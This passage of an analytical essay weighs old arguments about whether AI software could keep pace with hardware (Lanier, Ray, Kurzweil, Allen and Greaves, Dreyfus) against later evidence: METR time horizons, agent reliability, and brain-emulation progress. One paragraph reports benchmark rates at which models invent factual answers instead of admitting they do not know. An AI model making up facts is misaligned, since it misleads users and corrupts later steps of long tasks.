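Lanier left open whether programmers were to blame or whether the trouble was intrinsic to software. He thought this was the most important question about the future of mankind if the forecasts of Kurzweil and Moravec had any credibility at all. He offered what he admitted was only metaphorical support for the second answer. Evolution is fast when the changes are shallow, so germs quickly become resistant to a drug but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Computers similarly have applications that change quickly on top of operating systems that change slowly, and the slow layers usually set the limits.

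This led Lanier to consider and reject something close to the way AI actually developed. Some of his colleagues, he wrote, thought it enough to find one layer that can change fast and wait for Moore's law. Someone stuck with Linux might run a neural network on it, and the network would grow so huge and fast that it had "a moment of insight" and rewrote its own operating system. Lanier objected that in every known example, a layer that can change fast can't change very much. A programmer could write a new Java applet (a small program that runs inside a web page) quickly, but it would look much like every other applet. He was no more hopeful about programs that evolve by variation and selection. He enjoyed that research, but after more than a decade it had not improved software in general.

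Lanier expected that if software stayed bad for another twenty or thirty years, maintaining it would occupy almost everyone alive, on "a planet of helpdesks". He wrote that computers would not become brilliant engineers if the past half century of software was any guide to the next. He qualified this by saying he saw no evidence that Moore's law could outpace these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

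### Failure rates

The biologist Thomas Ray, who worked on evolution inside computers, made a related argument in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, an essay for a 2002 book of exchanges with Kurzweil. He pointed to "alarming failure rates" in the most complex things people had built, including space probes, the Pentium chip and operating systems. He argued that Moore's law was no reason to expect more complex software, because chips had become more powerful as engineers packed more components onto them, without their designs becoming exponentially more complex. The largest programs already had tens of millions of lines of code, and Ray thought it unlikely that people could produce and manage hundreds of millions or billions.

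This is thin evidence about failure rates, because a list of famous breakdowns leaves out the probes and chips that worked. The forecast about size has held up badly. By 2015 Google kept about two billion lines of code in one shared repository. The repository holds many programs, so it doesn't prove that anyone could write a single program of that size, but managing code on this scale is much of what Ray doubted was possible.

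Ray hoped to let programs evolve on spare computer time, in "wildlife reserves", and then search them for something useful. He acknowledged that programs evolved in this way had never contained more than several thousand bits of genetic information.

### Kurzweil's replies

Kurzweil answered Lanier in 2001 by accusing him of "engineer's pessimism", a colleague's phrase for being so deep in current difficulties that one misses the larger trend. His example was the human genome. In 1985, by his account, biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of it, and they doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. The job would take ten thousand years at a constant pace, but only about fourteen if the pace doubled every year. The example shows how badly people can underrate an exponential trend, but Lanier had argued that software didn't have one.

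Kurzweil therefore had to show that it did, and speech recognition was his best example. Between 1985 and 2001, the price of a speech recognition program fell from $5,000 to $50, its vocabulary grew from 1,000 words to 100,000, and the training it needed fell from three hours to five minutes. The 2001 program could also handle continuous speech, which the 1985 one couldn't.

Kurzweil estimated that productivity in programming generally doubled about every six years, compared with one year for hardware. Teams of three or four people in his companies could do in a few months what had taken a dozen people a year or more 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three, the work fell from 144 person-months to about 10, so productivity doubled every six to seven years. The anecdote is consistent with the estimate, but both come from one man's memory. If productivity kept doubling every six years,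 programmers would be about 28 times as productive in 2030 as in 2001. He didn't suggest that this alone would produce intelligent software.

He answered the argument about brittleness by pointing to the software that lands aircraft and monitors patients in intensive care. He knew of no crash caused by automatic landing software, but he did know of crashes caused by human pilots. This refutes the claim that complex software always breaks. But Lanier had said that people could approach reliability "only at great expense", and aircraft software fits that description and does only one narrow job.

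Kurzweil worked in pattern recognition, where engineers used neural networks and other "self-organizing" methods whose behaviour the designer can't fully predict. His most important point, made almost in passing, was that such methods could make a system more complex without the brittleness of explicitly programmed logic, though he added that they were no easy short cut.

### From 82 years to one minute

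Ten years later, Kurzweil cited a more striking number in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), his answer to Paul Allen. It came from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin, and appeared in *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report to the US president by PCAST, a council of scientific advisers. Grötschel looked at linear programming, a method for finding the best plan (the cheapest production schedule, for instance) that respects a long list of limits. One benchmark planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 took about a minute in 2003.

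There are about 43 million minutes in 82 years, so the speed-up was 43 million-fold. Grötschel divided it like this:

43,000,000 = 1,000 (faster processors) × 43,000 (better algorithms).

The 2003 computer would have needed 30 days to run the 1988 algorithm, while the 1988 computer could have run the 2003 algorithm in about 17 hours if it had enough memory. Over the 15 years, processor speed doubled every 18 months and the speed of the algorithms doubled about once a year.

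The 82-year figure is an estimate, not a measured running time. Slides by the optimisation company Gurobi (2017) describe a test on what is apparently the same problem, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. The testers ran the 1988 version of a commercial program on a much newer computer.

One benchmark is enough to refute the claim that software can't keep up with hardware, but not to show that software generally does keep up. The council wrote that algorithms had outpaced processors "in many areas", but as Thompson (2021) points out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, it supported this with data on linear solvers. People also tend to quote a benchmark like this one because its progress was spectacular. The example also doesn't address Lanier's main complaint, because a planning program that runs 43,000 times faster can still crash and still can't detect that somebody typed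 the wrong factory into the plan.

Measurements from AI are more relevant. The table compares Kurzweil's estimate and Grötschel's benchmark with two measures of how fast AI training has become more efficient. The last column shows what each yearly rate would amount to over 15 years.

| What improved | Gain per year | Gain over 15 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' productivity (Kurzweil's 2001 estimate) | 1.12-fold | 6-fold |
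| Algorithms for Grötschel's planning problem, 1988–2003 | 2-fold | 43,000-fold |
| Training an image network to match one from 2012 | 1.7-fold | 2,400-fold |
| Training AI models in general (Epoch AI's data, used in the reassessment of Cotra's forecast) | 3-fold | 14 million-fold |

The final figure in the last row is only for comparison, because nobody has 15 years of data for that row. Still, a threefold gain each year is well ahead of recent gains in AI chips. Software in AI has therefore improved faster than hardware, the opposite of Lanier's "reverse Moore's Law". These rates measure how quickly developers have reduced the computing needed to reach a level of ability that somebody has already reached, so they don't show how far ability can go.

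### Programs that nobody writes line by line

Ray pictured intelligent software as a bigger version of the software he knew, with more lines of code and more people to manage them. Lanier's complaints about legacy code apply to the same kind of program, in which each new ability needs new code that works with all the old code. For example, a rule-based translation program needs separate entries for a bank that keeps money and the bank of a river, and rules for choosing between them. Each new rule can break translations that used to be correct.

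Developers of a neural network write only the code that sets it up and trains it, which can be a few hundred lines for a small language model. None of that code is about banks or rivers. The model's ability to tell them apart is in its weights, of which GPT-3 had 175 billion. Developers can get a more capable model by using more weights and more text with much the same code. Because nobody had to manage the parts one by one, companies built systems with far more parts than Ray thought anyone could manage.

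Training also makes errors less catastrophic. An ordinary program usually rejects a misspelt command, but a misspelt word in a question to a language model usually shifts the probabilities of the next words only a little, and the answer is often the same. Training aims to lower the average error over an enormous number of examples, so no single example has to come out right.

This is why Lanier's phrase about "perfection in a universe that prefers statistics", which was a complaint about computers in 2000, could now pass for an explanation of why language models work. Lanier could have seen a hint of this at the time. He admitted that he was being a little unfair to software, since speech recognition and translation had improved. Both fields were turning to statistical methods.

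Lanier's argument against the giant neural network has not held up. Its main premise was that whatever changes fast can't change much. Developers have retrained the same basic design, the transformer, at larger and larger scales, and its abilities have changed greatly while it ran on fairly conventional computers, mostly under Linux. These changes came about because people chose the data, paid for the chips and kept improving the methods, not through a moment of insight. Lanier could fairly reply that the transformer was one of the "unforeseen intellectual achievements" he had asked for. That would make his prediction defensible but very weak, since almost any advance in AI could count as an unforeseen achievement.

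He was right that the computation needed can grow faster than the amount of data. A standard transformer compares each part of a text with every other part, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Under scaling laws, large increases in computation also bring only small improvements. Companies have dealt with these problems partly by finding better methods and partly by spending a great deal of money.

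Trained networks are also harder to correct than ordinary programs. When a language model gets a fact wrong, there is no faulty line of code to fix, as there would be in a payroll program, and retraining the model to correct the fact may change other answers. Lanier wanted software that was "reliable but modifiable", and networks still fall short in both respects.

### Small errors over many steps

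What survives of the software argument is the claim that unreliability limits what people can use AI for. It matters most for agents, because their jobs take many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a job needs 100 steps in a row. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the job, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

| Success per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
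|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

Each tenfold cut in the error rate lets an agent do jobs ten times as long with the same chance of success. The calculation underestimates the chance of success if the agent can repair its mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes nine errors in ten leaves errors in only 0.1% of steps, which raises its chance of completing a 100-step job from 37% to 90%. Coding agents repair mistakes this way when they run a program, read the error message and try again.

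METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates models' time horizons by giving the models software tasks that people have also done. In January 2026, it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more (METR 2026).

METR estimates that GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds and GPT-3 had one of nine seconds. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's results for GPT-5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 50% figure for Claude Opus 4.6. Huxiu reported the figures for GPT-6 Astra.

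| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | about 1 hour | about 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about 12 hours | 70 minutes | about 10 |

If an agent made fatal errors at a constant rate, its 50% horizon would be only about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 divided by ln 0.8). The actual ratios are much larger, so this simple compounding model is incomplete. Probably tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, and an agent nearly always succeeds at some and nearly always fails at others. Retrying helps when a failure was due to bad luck, but not much when the agent can't do the task.

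The horizons are rough estimates. For Opus 4.6, Cotra, who now works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the collection. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers needed to finish the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

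Multiplying the length of tasks AI can do by the same factor isn't always equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that tasks that take 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The trend in METR's data is therefore more reliable than any single number, but even the trend doesn't correspond neatly to growth in ability.

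Most of these tasks also have answers that a computer can check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes METR's attempt to test models on much longer tasks and on some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two of the results. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

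### Unreliable at work

Figures from inside the AI companies are lower than METR's. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, reconstructed from general benchmark scores, with OpenAI's estimate for its own research work. The first is 133 times the second, which puts OpenAI's figure at about 12 minutes. Much of this gap comes from the reconstruction, since the 70 minutes reported for Astra is only about six times OpenAI's figure. A sixfold gap is still large, and it fits Naam's explanation that real work is messier than a benchmark. Epoch AI had similar trouble when it tried recent models on its own staff's work.

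AI agents' performance varies a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI found agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

Agents can also go wrong by making up a fact when they don't know it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this by asking factual questions and counting how often, among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon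 at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These percentages apply only to the questions a model does not answer correctly. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives a wrong answer about 18% of the time. With a 4% guessing rate, it would do so about 1% of the time. The difference matters a great deal in a long job, because an agent builds later steps on an invented fact, whereas a person or a search engine can supply a fact that the agent reports as missing. Guessing rates vary widely among leading models, which suggests that frequent guessing is avoidable in trained networks. This counts against the idea that software's unreliability is intrinsic, at least for this kind of error.

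But AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers use coding agents throughout the day and contribute code faster, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. The agents are doing work that Lanier thought computers would be hopeless at, even though they fail more often than an employer would accept from a human programmer.

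The likely reason is that code is easy to check. A programmer can quickly run the tests, read the changes and throw away a bad attempt. If an agent succeeds half the time, its attempts are independent and the tests catch every failure, then four attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't fully independent and tests miss things, so the true figure is lower, but a tool that fails this often can still save a lot of time. The same agent would be useless for sending payments that nobody could reverse. Unreliability limits the use of AI, as the software critics expected. How much it does so depends on how easily mistakes can be caught, whereas the critics expected it to depend mainly on how complicated the task was.

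Heavy use doesn't prove quality, and a point Lanier made in 2000 about much simpler programs applies here. He wrote that Americans were borrowing money they didn't need to improve their credit ratings, and so making themselves stupid to make the rating software look smart. Some of the success of coding agents may likewise come from programmers who have learned to divide their work into pieces an agent can handle.

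## Evidence from neuroscience

Kurzweil expected researchers to derive intelligent software from the brain, by working out what each region does and writing programs that do the same. In October 2011 Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist at Allen's company Vulcan, criticized this plan in a *Technology Review* article called "The Singularity Isn't Near". Allen had been funding brain research for years, and had founded the Allen Institute for Brain Science in Seattle in 2003.

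### Three routes to the software

The article's target was Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into steps, which come down to these:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. That software must come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a copy of a brain, or from something equivalent that people build from scratch.
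3. None of the three will be available by 2045.

Allen and Greaves focused mostly on scientific understanding. In a passage quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that Kurzweil's timetable would require "a massive acceleration of our scientific progress". They saw no sign of one in the history of neuroscience. Important discoveries, such as the finding that the adult brain keeps rewiring itself, had come at irregular intervals and made researchers reconsider what they thought they had settled.

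Copying a brain seemed easier than understanding one, since it might not require knowing why the brain works. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relays the objection that a brain scan shows where the neurons are but not how each one behaves. Similarly, a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because it leaves out how the parts work together.

They gave the least support for dismissing AI software built from scratch. They called existing AI "narrow, rigid, and brittle", as quoted by Big Think, and said that AI research wasn't improving exponentially and faced the same growing complexity as brain science. AI Impacts concludes that the article doesn't provide enough evidence to judge these claims. The article doesn't measure how fast AI was improving or how far it had to go, so "slow" and "far" don't imply any particular date. This gap is serious because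 the argument fails if even one route to general AI remains open.

Even so, Allen and Greaves made the bold forecast that people at the end of the century would still be wondering whether the singularity was near.

### The complexity brake

Their reason for expecting such a long wait was the "complexity brake", the claim that understanding the brain gets harder the more scientists learn about it. Each advance reveals more detail, which requires more specialised knowledge and theories that expand to cover it. A computer's memory contains billions of identical transistors, so an engineer who understands one understands them all. But in the brain, according to a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, evolution and environment have refined "every individual structure and neural circuit". Allen told Forbes that engineering a brain was like a medieval blacksmith trying to reverse-engineer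 a jet plane.

Kling, an economist, thought the complexity brake also applied to cancer research and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that the world seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had exposed previously unknown complexity. Both have a point, and the brake is hard to test because a good theory can make many old observations easy to explain while also raising new questions.

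Research can also speed up even as each new finding takes more work. If the work per finding grows 10% a year while better instruments make researchers 20% more productive each year, output rises by a factor of 1.20 / 1.10, or about 9% a year. Allen and Greaves described this brake on progress but never compared it with the improvement in tools.

### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil replied within about a week, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he had parodied. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that takes Allen's side, quotes the reply at length.

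Kurzweil used an analogy from physics to answer the objection that discoveries come irregularly. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, yet the gas as a whole follows precise laws. He argued that individual research projects are likewise unpredictable, but the overall trend is smooth. The analogy is reasonable for the price of computing, which thousands of companies push down in small steps. It works much less well for understanding the brain, where progress may depend on a few ideas that nobody has had yet and has no unit of measurement like calculations per dollar.

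Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He planned to learn how types of neurons work and how modules connect, and then apply the methods he found to AI. He remarked in passing that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight as to how the brain performs similar functions". He meant that brain research could speed AI up, but he could also have concluded that AI might not need it.

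### How much design fits in a genome

Kurzweil's most interesting reply was that if evolution had refined every circuit separately, the design of the brain would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome can hold.

His numbers are easy to reconstruct. Picking out one of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, or 4.6 bytes, so a list of where all the connections lead needs

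10¹⁴ connections × 4.6 bytes ≈ 460 trillion bytes.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounded up to 800 million. Much of it is repetition. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, from 2002, he said that ordinary data compression shrinks it about thirtyfold, to about 23 million bytes, which was less than Microsoft Word took up. He had given Lanier the same figure in 2001. His 2005 book, reprinted in part in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, gave 30 to 100 million bytes of design information. The change hardly affects the argument, since even the highest figure is millions of times too small to list the brain's connections.

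Kurzweil argued that the genome contains rules for growing the brain's wiring. The rules produce the same kinds of module repeatedly (he estimated a billion pattern recognisers in the cortex), with much randomness in the connections, and experience then reshapes the result. The finished brain holds far more information than the genome. He concluded that the brain's initial design was "a level of complexity we can manage".

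This reply works against the literal wording of Allen and Greaves, because evolution can't have specified every circuit individually. But they had written "evolution and environmental factors", and the genome doesn't contain what the environment adds.

### Myers and the seed

The biologist P. Z. Myers had attacked the genome argument a year earlier, after reports of a talk in which Kurzweil suggested that a million lines of code might be enough to simulate a brain. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski agreed with that estimate. In a post that Gizmodo republished as *Ray Kurzweil does not understand the brain*, Myers objected that a genome is mostly a parts list for proteins, not a program for a brain. Those proteins fold, interact with other proteins and build cells that signal to one another. A programmer would have to simulate all of that to get from the sequence to a brain, and at the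 time nobody could reliably predict even how a protein folds.

Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome, and only wanted to show how complex the brain's design could be. Myers's *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* argued more generally that the size of a seed doesn't limit the complexity of the result when later steps keep adding information. For example, counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show how much information went into the games that run on it, and a perfect software copy of the chip wouldn't include *Halo: Reach*.

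The two men partly talked past each other, since Kurzweil had said himself that the finished brain holds millions of times more information than the genome. What they really disagreed about was how much of the added information an engineer would have to discover. Random wiring adds a lot, but an engineer can use different random numbers. Experience adds a lot too, and an engineer can supply training data instead. What is left is the machinery that reads the genome. A description is only short for a reader who already knows the language, so the fair comparison is

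length of the program ≤ length of the compressed genome + length of a program that does what the growing embryo does with it.

Kurzweil's 23 million bytes cover only the first term on the right. Nobody knew the second, and this is where Myers's complaint about protein folding belongs. (DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction of single proteins' shapes in 2020. Nobody can yet simulate the growth of a brain.)

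A short program can also be very hard to find. There are 2 to the power of 184 million different files of 23 million bytes, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce this one.

Deep learning later provided a rough test. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 billion bytes at two bytes each, about 15,000 times Kurzweil's figure for the brain's design, while the code that sets up and trains such a network is tiny. The evidence favours Kurzweil's view that a compact recipe plus learning can produce something enormously complex and capable. Myers was right that the recipe doesn't contain everything needed, since GPT-3's code produces gibberish without the text and the 10²³ calculations used in training. He was also right that the genome's small size didn't make the brain easy to reverse-engineer. Knowing that size didn't show researchers how to do it, and the compact recipe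 that worked didn't come from the genome.

### A premise both sides shared

Allen and Greaves thought AI would have to wait for brain science, and many optimists largely agreed but expected a shorter wait. Kurzweil told Lanier in 2001 that there was "a specific game plan" for human-level AI. He called it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. His best evidence was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing and used the result to pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil said that reverse-engineering wasn't the only route, but in a 2013 interview he still gave 2029 as the date for a functioning artificial brain (O'Keefe, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, 2013).

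Others favored copying the brain without fully understanding it. The economist Robin Hanson thought the most plausible near-term route to AI was whole brain emulation, in which a computer model reproduces a brain's structure closely enough to behave as the brain does. The blog post *The Singularity and economic history* (2011) agreed, and doubted that AI would get far soon "without exploiting the one existing model at our disposal", though it said emulation might well take more than fifty years. Cannon's rebuttal of Allen, *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), argued that scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand.

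A few commenters in *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, a 2011 forum discussion, questioned the premise and thought Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence. But one of them, who worked on brain wiring at the time, also expected no prohibitive engineering difficulty in recording the brain in detail within 25 years.

### What became of the plan to copy a brain

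Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, made the most famous promise when he said in 2009 that a simulation of the human brain was possible within ten years. A commenter on Myers's post cited this as proof that a real expert disagreed with Myers. In 2013 the European Union made Markram's idea the centre of the Human Brain Project, which cost roughly €600 million over ten years. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against the project's direction in 2014. Markram lost control of the project, and it turned towards shared databases and software. It ended in 2023 without having simulated a human brain.

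Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford had been more careful in their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. They divided the task into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model and running the model, and they estimated the computing needed at different levels of detail. Simulating a human brain as a network of simple spiking neurons would take, by their estimate, about 10¹⁸ calculations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2022, but the models needed to emulate a human brain at that level of detail do not yet exist.

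The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and three co-authors, updates the roadmap. Its summary for journalists, MxSchons' *Press & Media*, identifies a shortage of experimental data as an obstacle and says that nobody has recorded any animal's full brain at single-neuron resolution. A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect but doesn't directly record how strongly they affect each other or how that changes.

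| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Best models so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about 300 | Complete since 1986 | Partial models of movement and simple responses |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | Female brain (2024); male brain and nerve cord (2026) | A simulated body walks and grooms, but forms no memories |
| Mouse | about 70 million | Pieces, including a cubic millimetre of visual cortex | The whole cortex in a resting state |
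| Human | about 86 billion | Small fragments | No whole-brain model built from a wiring map |

The nematode worm is a difficult case for anyone who thinks a map of a brain is nearly enough to simulate it. Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains* describes an early attempt in which researchers used machine learning to find values for each neuron that made a simulated worm react to a poke like a real one. Because they had fitted the model to this behaviour, the match doesn't show that the simulated neurons resembled the worm's. Volunteers began trying to simulate all 302 neurons in 2010, but many years later there was still no faithful simulation.

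The fly has gone better. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 neurons and about fifty million connections controlling a virtual body, which walks, turns and cleans its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that it uses "leaky integrate-and-fire" neurons. In its usual form, each one follows a simple rule:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + I

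V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting level, I the input from other neurons, and τ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, passes a signal on and resets. The rule doesn't change the strength of any connection, so the simulated fly can't learn. Getting recognisable behaviour from such crude neurons is decent evidence that wiring accounts for a lot of what a fly does, but weaker evidence that the simulation is accurate. MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares twelve earlier simulations and finds them strong on connectivity but with few tests against real behaviour.

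On 3 September 2026 an international team published a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, 2026). The map covers 166,700 neurons and took ten years to make, with 44 person-years spent correcting the automatic tracing, according to 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), a Chinese technology report. Two days after the map was published, a graduate student assisted by GPT-6 Astra had a version flying in the game Minecraft. Pinheiro (2026) says in *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* that none of this amounts to mind uploading.

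The institute Allen founded worked with Japanese researchers to simulate a whole mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on a supercomputer. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a model detailed enough to track electrical changes within the branches of single neurons. The model simulates the cortex only at rest. Tadashi Yamazaki, a member of the team, told the institute that it was "only the first step".

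### Brain science was slow

Allen and Greaves were right about the pace of neuroscience. Kurzweil told the Edge gathering in 2002 that there would be a model of how the human brain works within 25 years, or by 2027, but no such model is close.

His trend was also too steep. In 2001 he wrote that the speed and cost-effectiveness of human brain scanning were doubling every year, which would give a 33-million-fold improvement in 25 years. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says that the number of neurons researchers can record at once in small animals has grown about 100-fold in that time, doubling every 3.8 years. The comparison is loose because the technologies differ, but mapping costs have fallen at a similar rate. MxSchons puts them at about $16,000 per neuron in 1986, heading towards $1 by 2030, which means they halve about every three years.

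That is still exponential progress, which Allen and Greaves didn't expect from neuroscience, but it starts very far from a human brain. At the rate of the male fly project, correcting a map of a mouse brain would take about 18,000 person-years, and a human one about 23 million. Software will greatly reduce this work. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for correcting a mouse map by hand.

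It is harder to say whether the complexity brake explains the slowness. The worm is evidence that it does, since researchers have had its full wiring diagram for forty years and still do not fully understand its 302 neurons. But the slowness could also come from a shortage of data, which better measurements could fix, or from a shortage of researchers. Schons, announcing the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, counts fewer than 500 people in the world who work on brain emulation. With so few people, such a large job would be slow even if it never got harder. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between the size of the maps and researchers' ability to record activity across them, which is some evidence of a bottleneck that has little to do with theories becoming unmanageable.

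### AI did not have to wait for it

Some ideas in deep learning came from neuroscience. The artificial neuron goes back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which treated nerve cells as simple logical devices. The image networks that won the ImageNet contest build on a design that Kunihiko Fukushima published in 1980. He modeled its alternating layers on two kinds of cells that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the cat's visual cortex. One kind responds to an edge in a particular position, and the other responds to an edge anywhere within a small area.

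Those ideas were decades old when Allen and Greaves wrote. The later breakthroughs depended very little on neuroscience findings after 2000. Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight, comes from calculus, and neuroscientists have long doubted that the brain does anything quite like it. The designers of the transformer were trying to improve machine translation. Legg and his DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis took neuroscience seriously as a source of ideas, but DeepMind never needed a finished theory of the brain.

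Allen and Greaves wrote that people couldn't create the software for a singularity "without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition." There has been no singularity by Kurzweil's definition, so their claim could still be true. But it was a very poor guide to what AI could do without such an understanding. Nobody derived GPT-6 Astra from a theory of human thought, yet it can often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person hours, far beyond what the chess and diagnosis programs they had in mind could do.

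AI development roughly followed Allen and Greaves's third route, the one they had argued against least. "From scratch" isn't quite the right name for it, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human-written text. They reproduce some of what brains do without copying how brains do it. Neither Allen and Greaves's three routes nor Kurzweil's game plan clearly included this approach.

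By 2026, AI was helping neuroscience more than neuroscience was helping AI. Neural networks trace neurons through the microscope images that researchers use to build connectomes, and a language model helped put the fly into Minecraft. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* asks whether emulation could arrive early enough to make AGI development safer. In 2011, most people on either side of the argument would have thought that question was backwards.

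## Whether success on narrow tasks could lead to general ability

Allen and Greaves mentioned AI's record only briefly, but other sceptics treated it as their best evidence. By 2012 the field had had half a century of successes, and each had stayed in the domain where it began. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second but couldn't play draughts. Watson found answers to quiz clues in a huge store of text, and Deep Blue's chess search didn't help IBM build it. Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities", though anyone who could answer as many clues as Watson would have known that Toronto isn't in the United States. IBM later tried to turn Watson into a medical adviser, and a cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million on the attempt before shelving it.

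The sceptics concluded that a hundred more successes like these would produce a hundred more programs, and no general one.

### The monkey and the moon

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had been making this argument for longer than almost anyone. In a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, he compared AI to alchemy and sorted intelligent activity into four kinds. *Dreyfus on the “Fringe”* (White, 2019) describes these four kinds, and the last column of the table adds what happened later.

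| Kind of task | Examples | Could AI do it? (Dreyfus, 1965) | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Replacing words from a mechanical dictionary, finding a way through a maze by trial and error | Yes | Routine |
| Simple formal | Games small enough to count out every move, proofs under explicit rules | Yes | Routine |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, finding regularities in a pattern | Only partly | Programs beat the best players at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016 |
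| Non-formal | Reading distorted patterns, translating natural language, making sense of an unstructured problem | No, as a matter of principle | Networks read and translate well, and are weaker on unstructured problems |

Dreyfus thought that real progress on the last two kinds would require a completely different sort of computer, of which the brain was the only existing example.

Dreyfus went over the history again in a 2012 article, "A History of First Step Fallacies". He took the name of the fallacy from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. Dreyfus argued that calling an early success a first step assumes that a last step exists. Someone climbing a hill, he pointed out, has no assurance of reaching the sky by carrying on. An earlier paper of his, which White quotes, described the first monkey to climb a tree claiming to be making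 progress towards the moon.

Dreyfus had plenty of cases to draw on. In the 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote programs that solved puzzles and proved theorems in logic, and in 1958 they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost forty years. *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, the notes of a talk he gave in Houston, describes how the interesting work then moved to MIT, where Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU carried out commands given in English. SHRDLU worked because it dealt only with a simulated table of toy blocks, which Winograd could describe completely in the program. Nobody managed to extend the method to a world too complex to describe completely.

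In the 1980s Edward Feigenbaum promoted expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's rules, in a book about Japan's huge Fifth Generation project. The project ended in the early 1990s, far short of its aims. Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand, was another of Dreyfus's examples.

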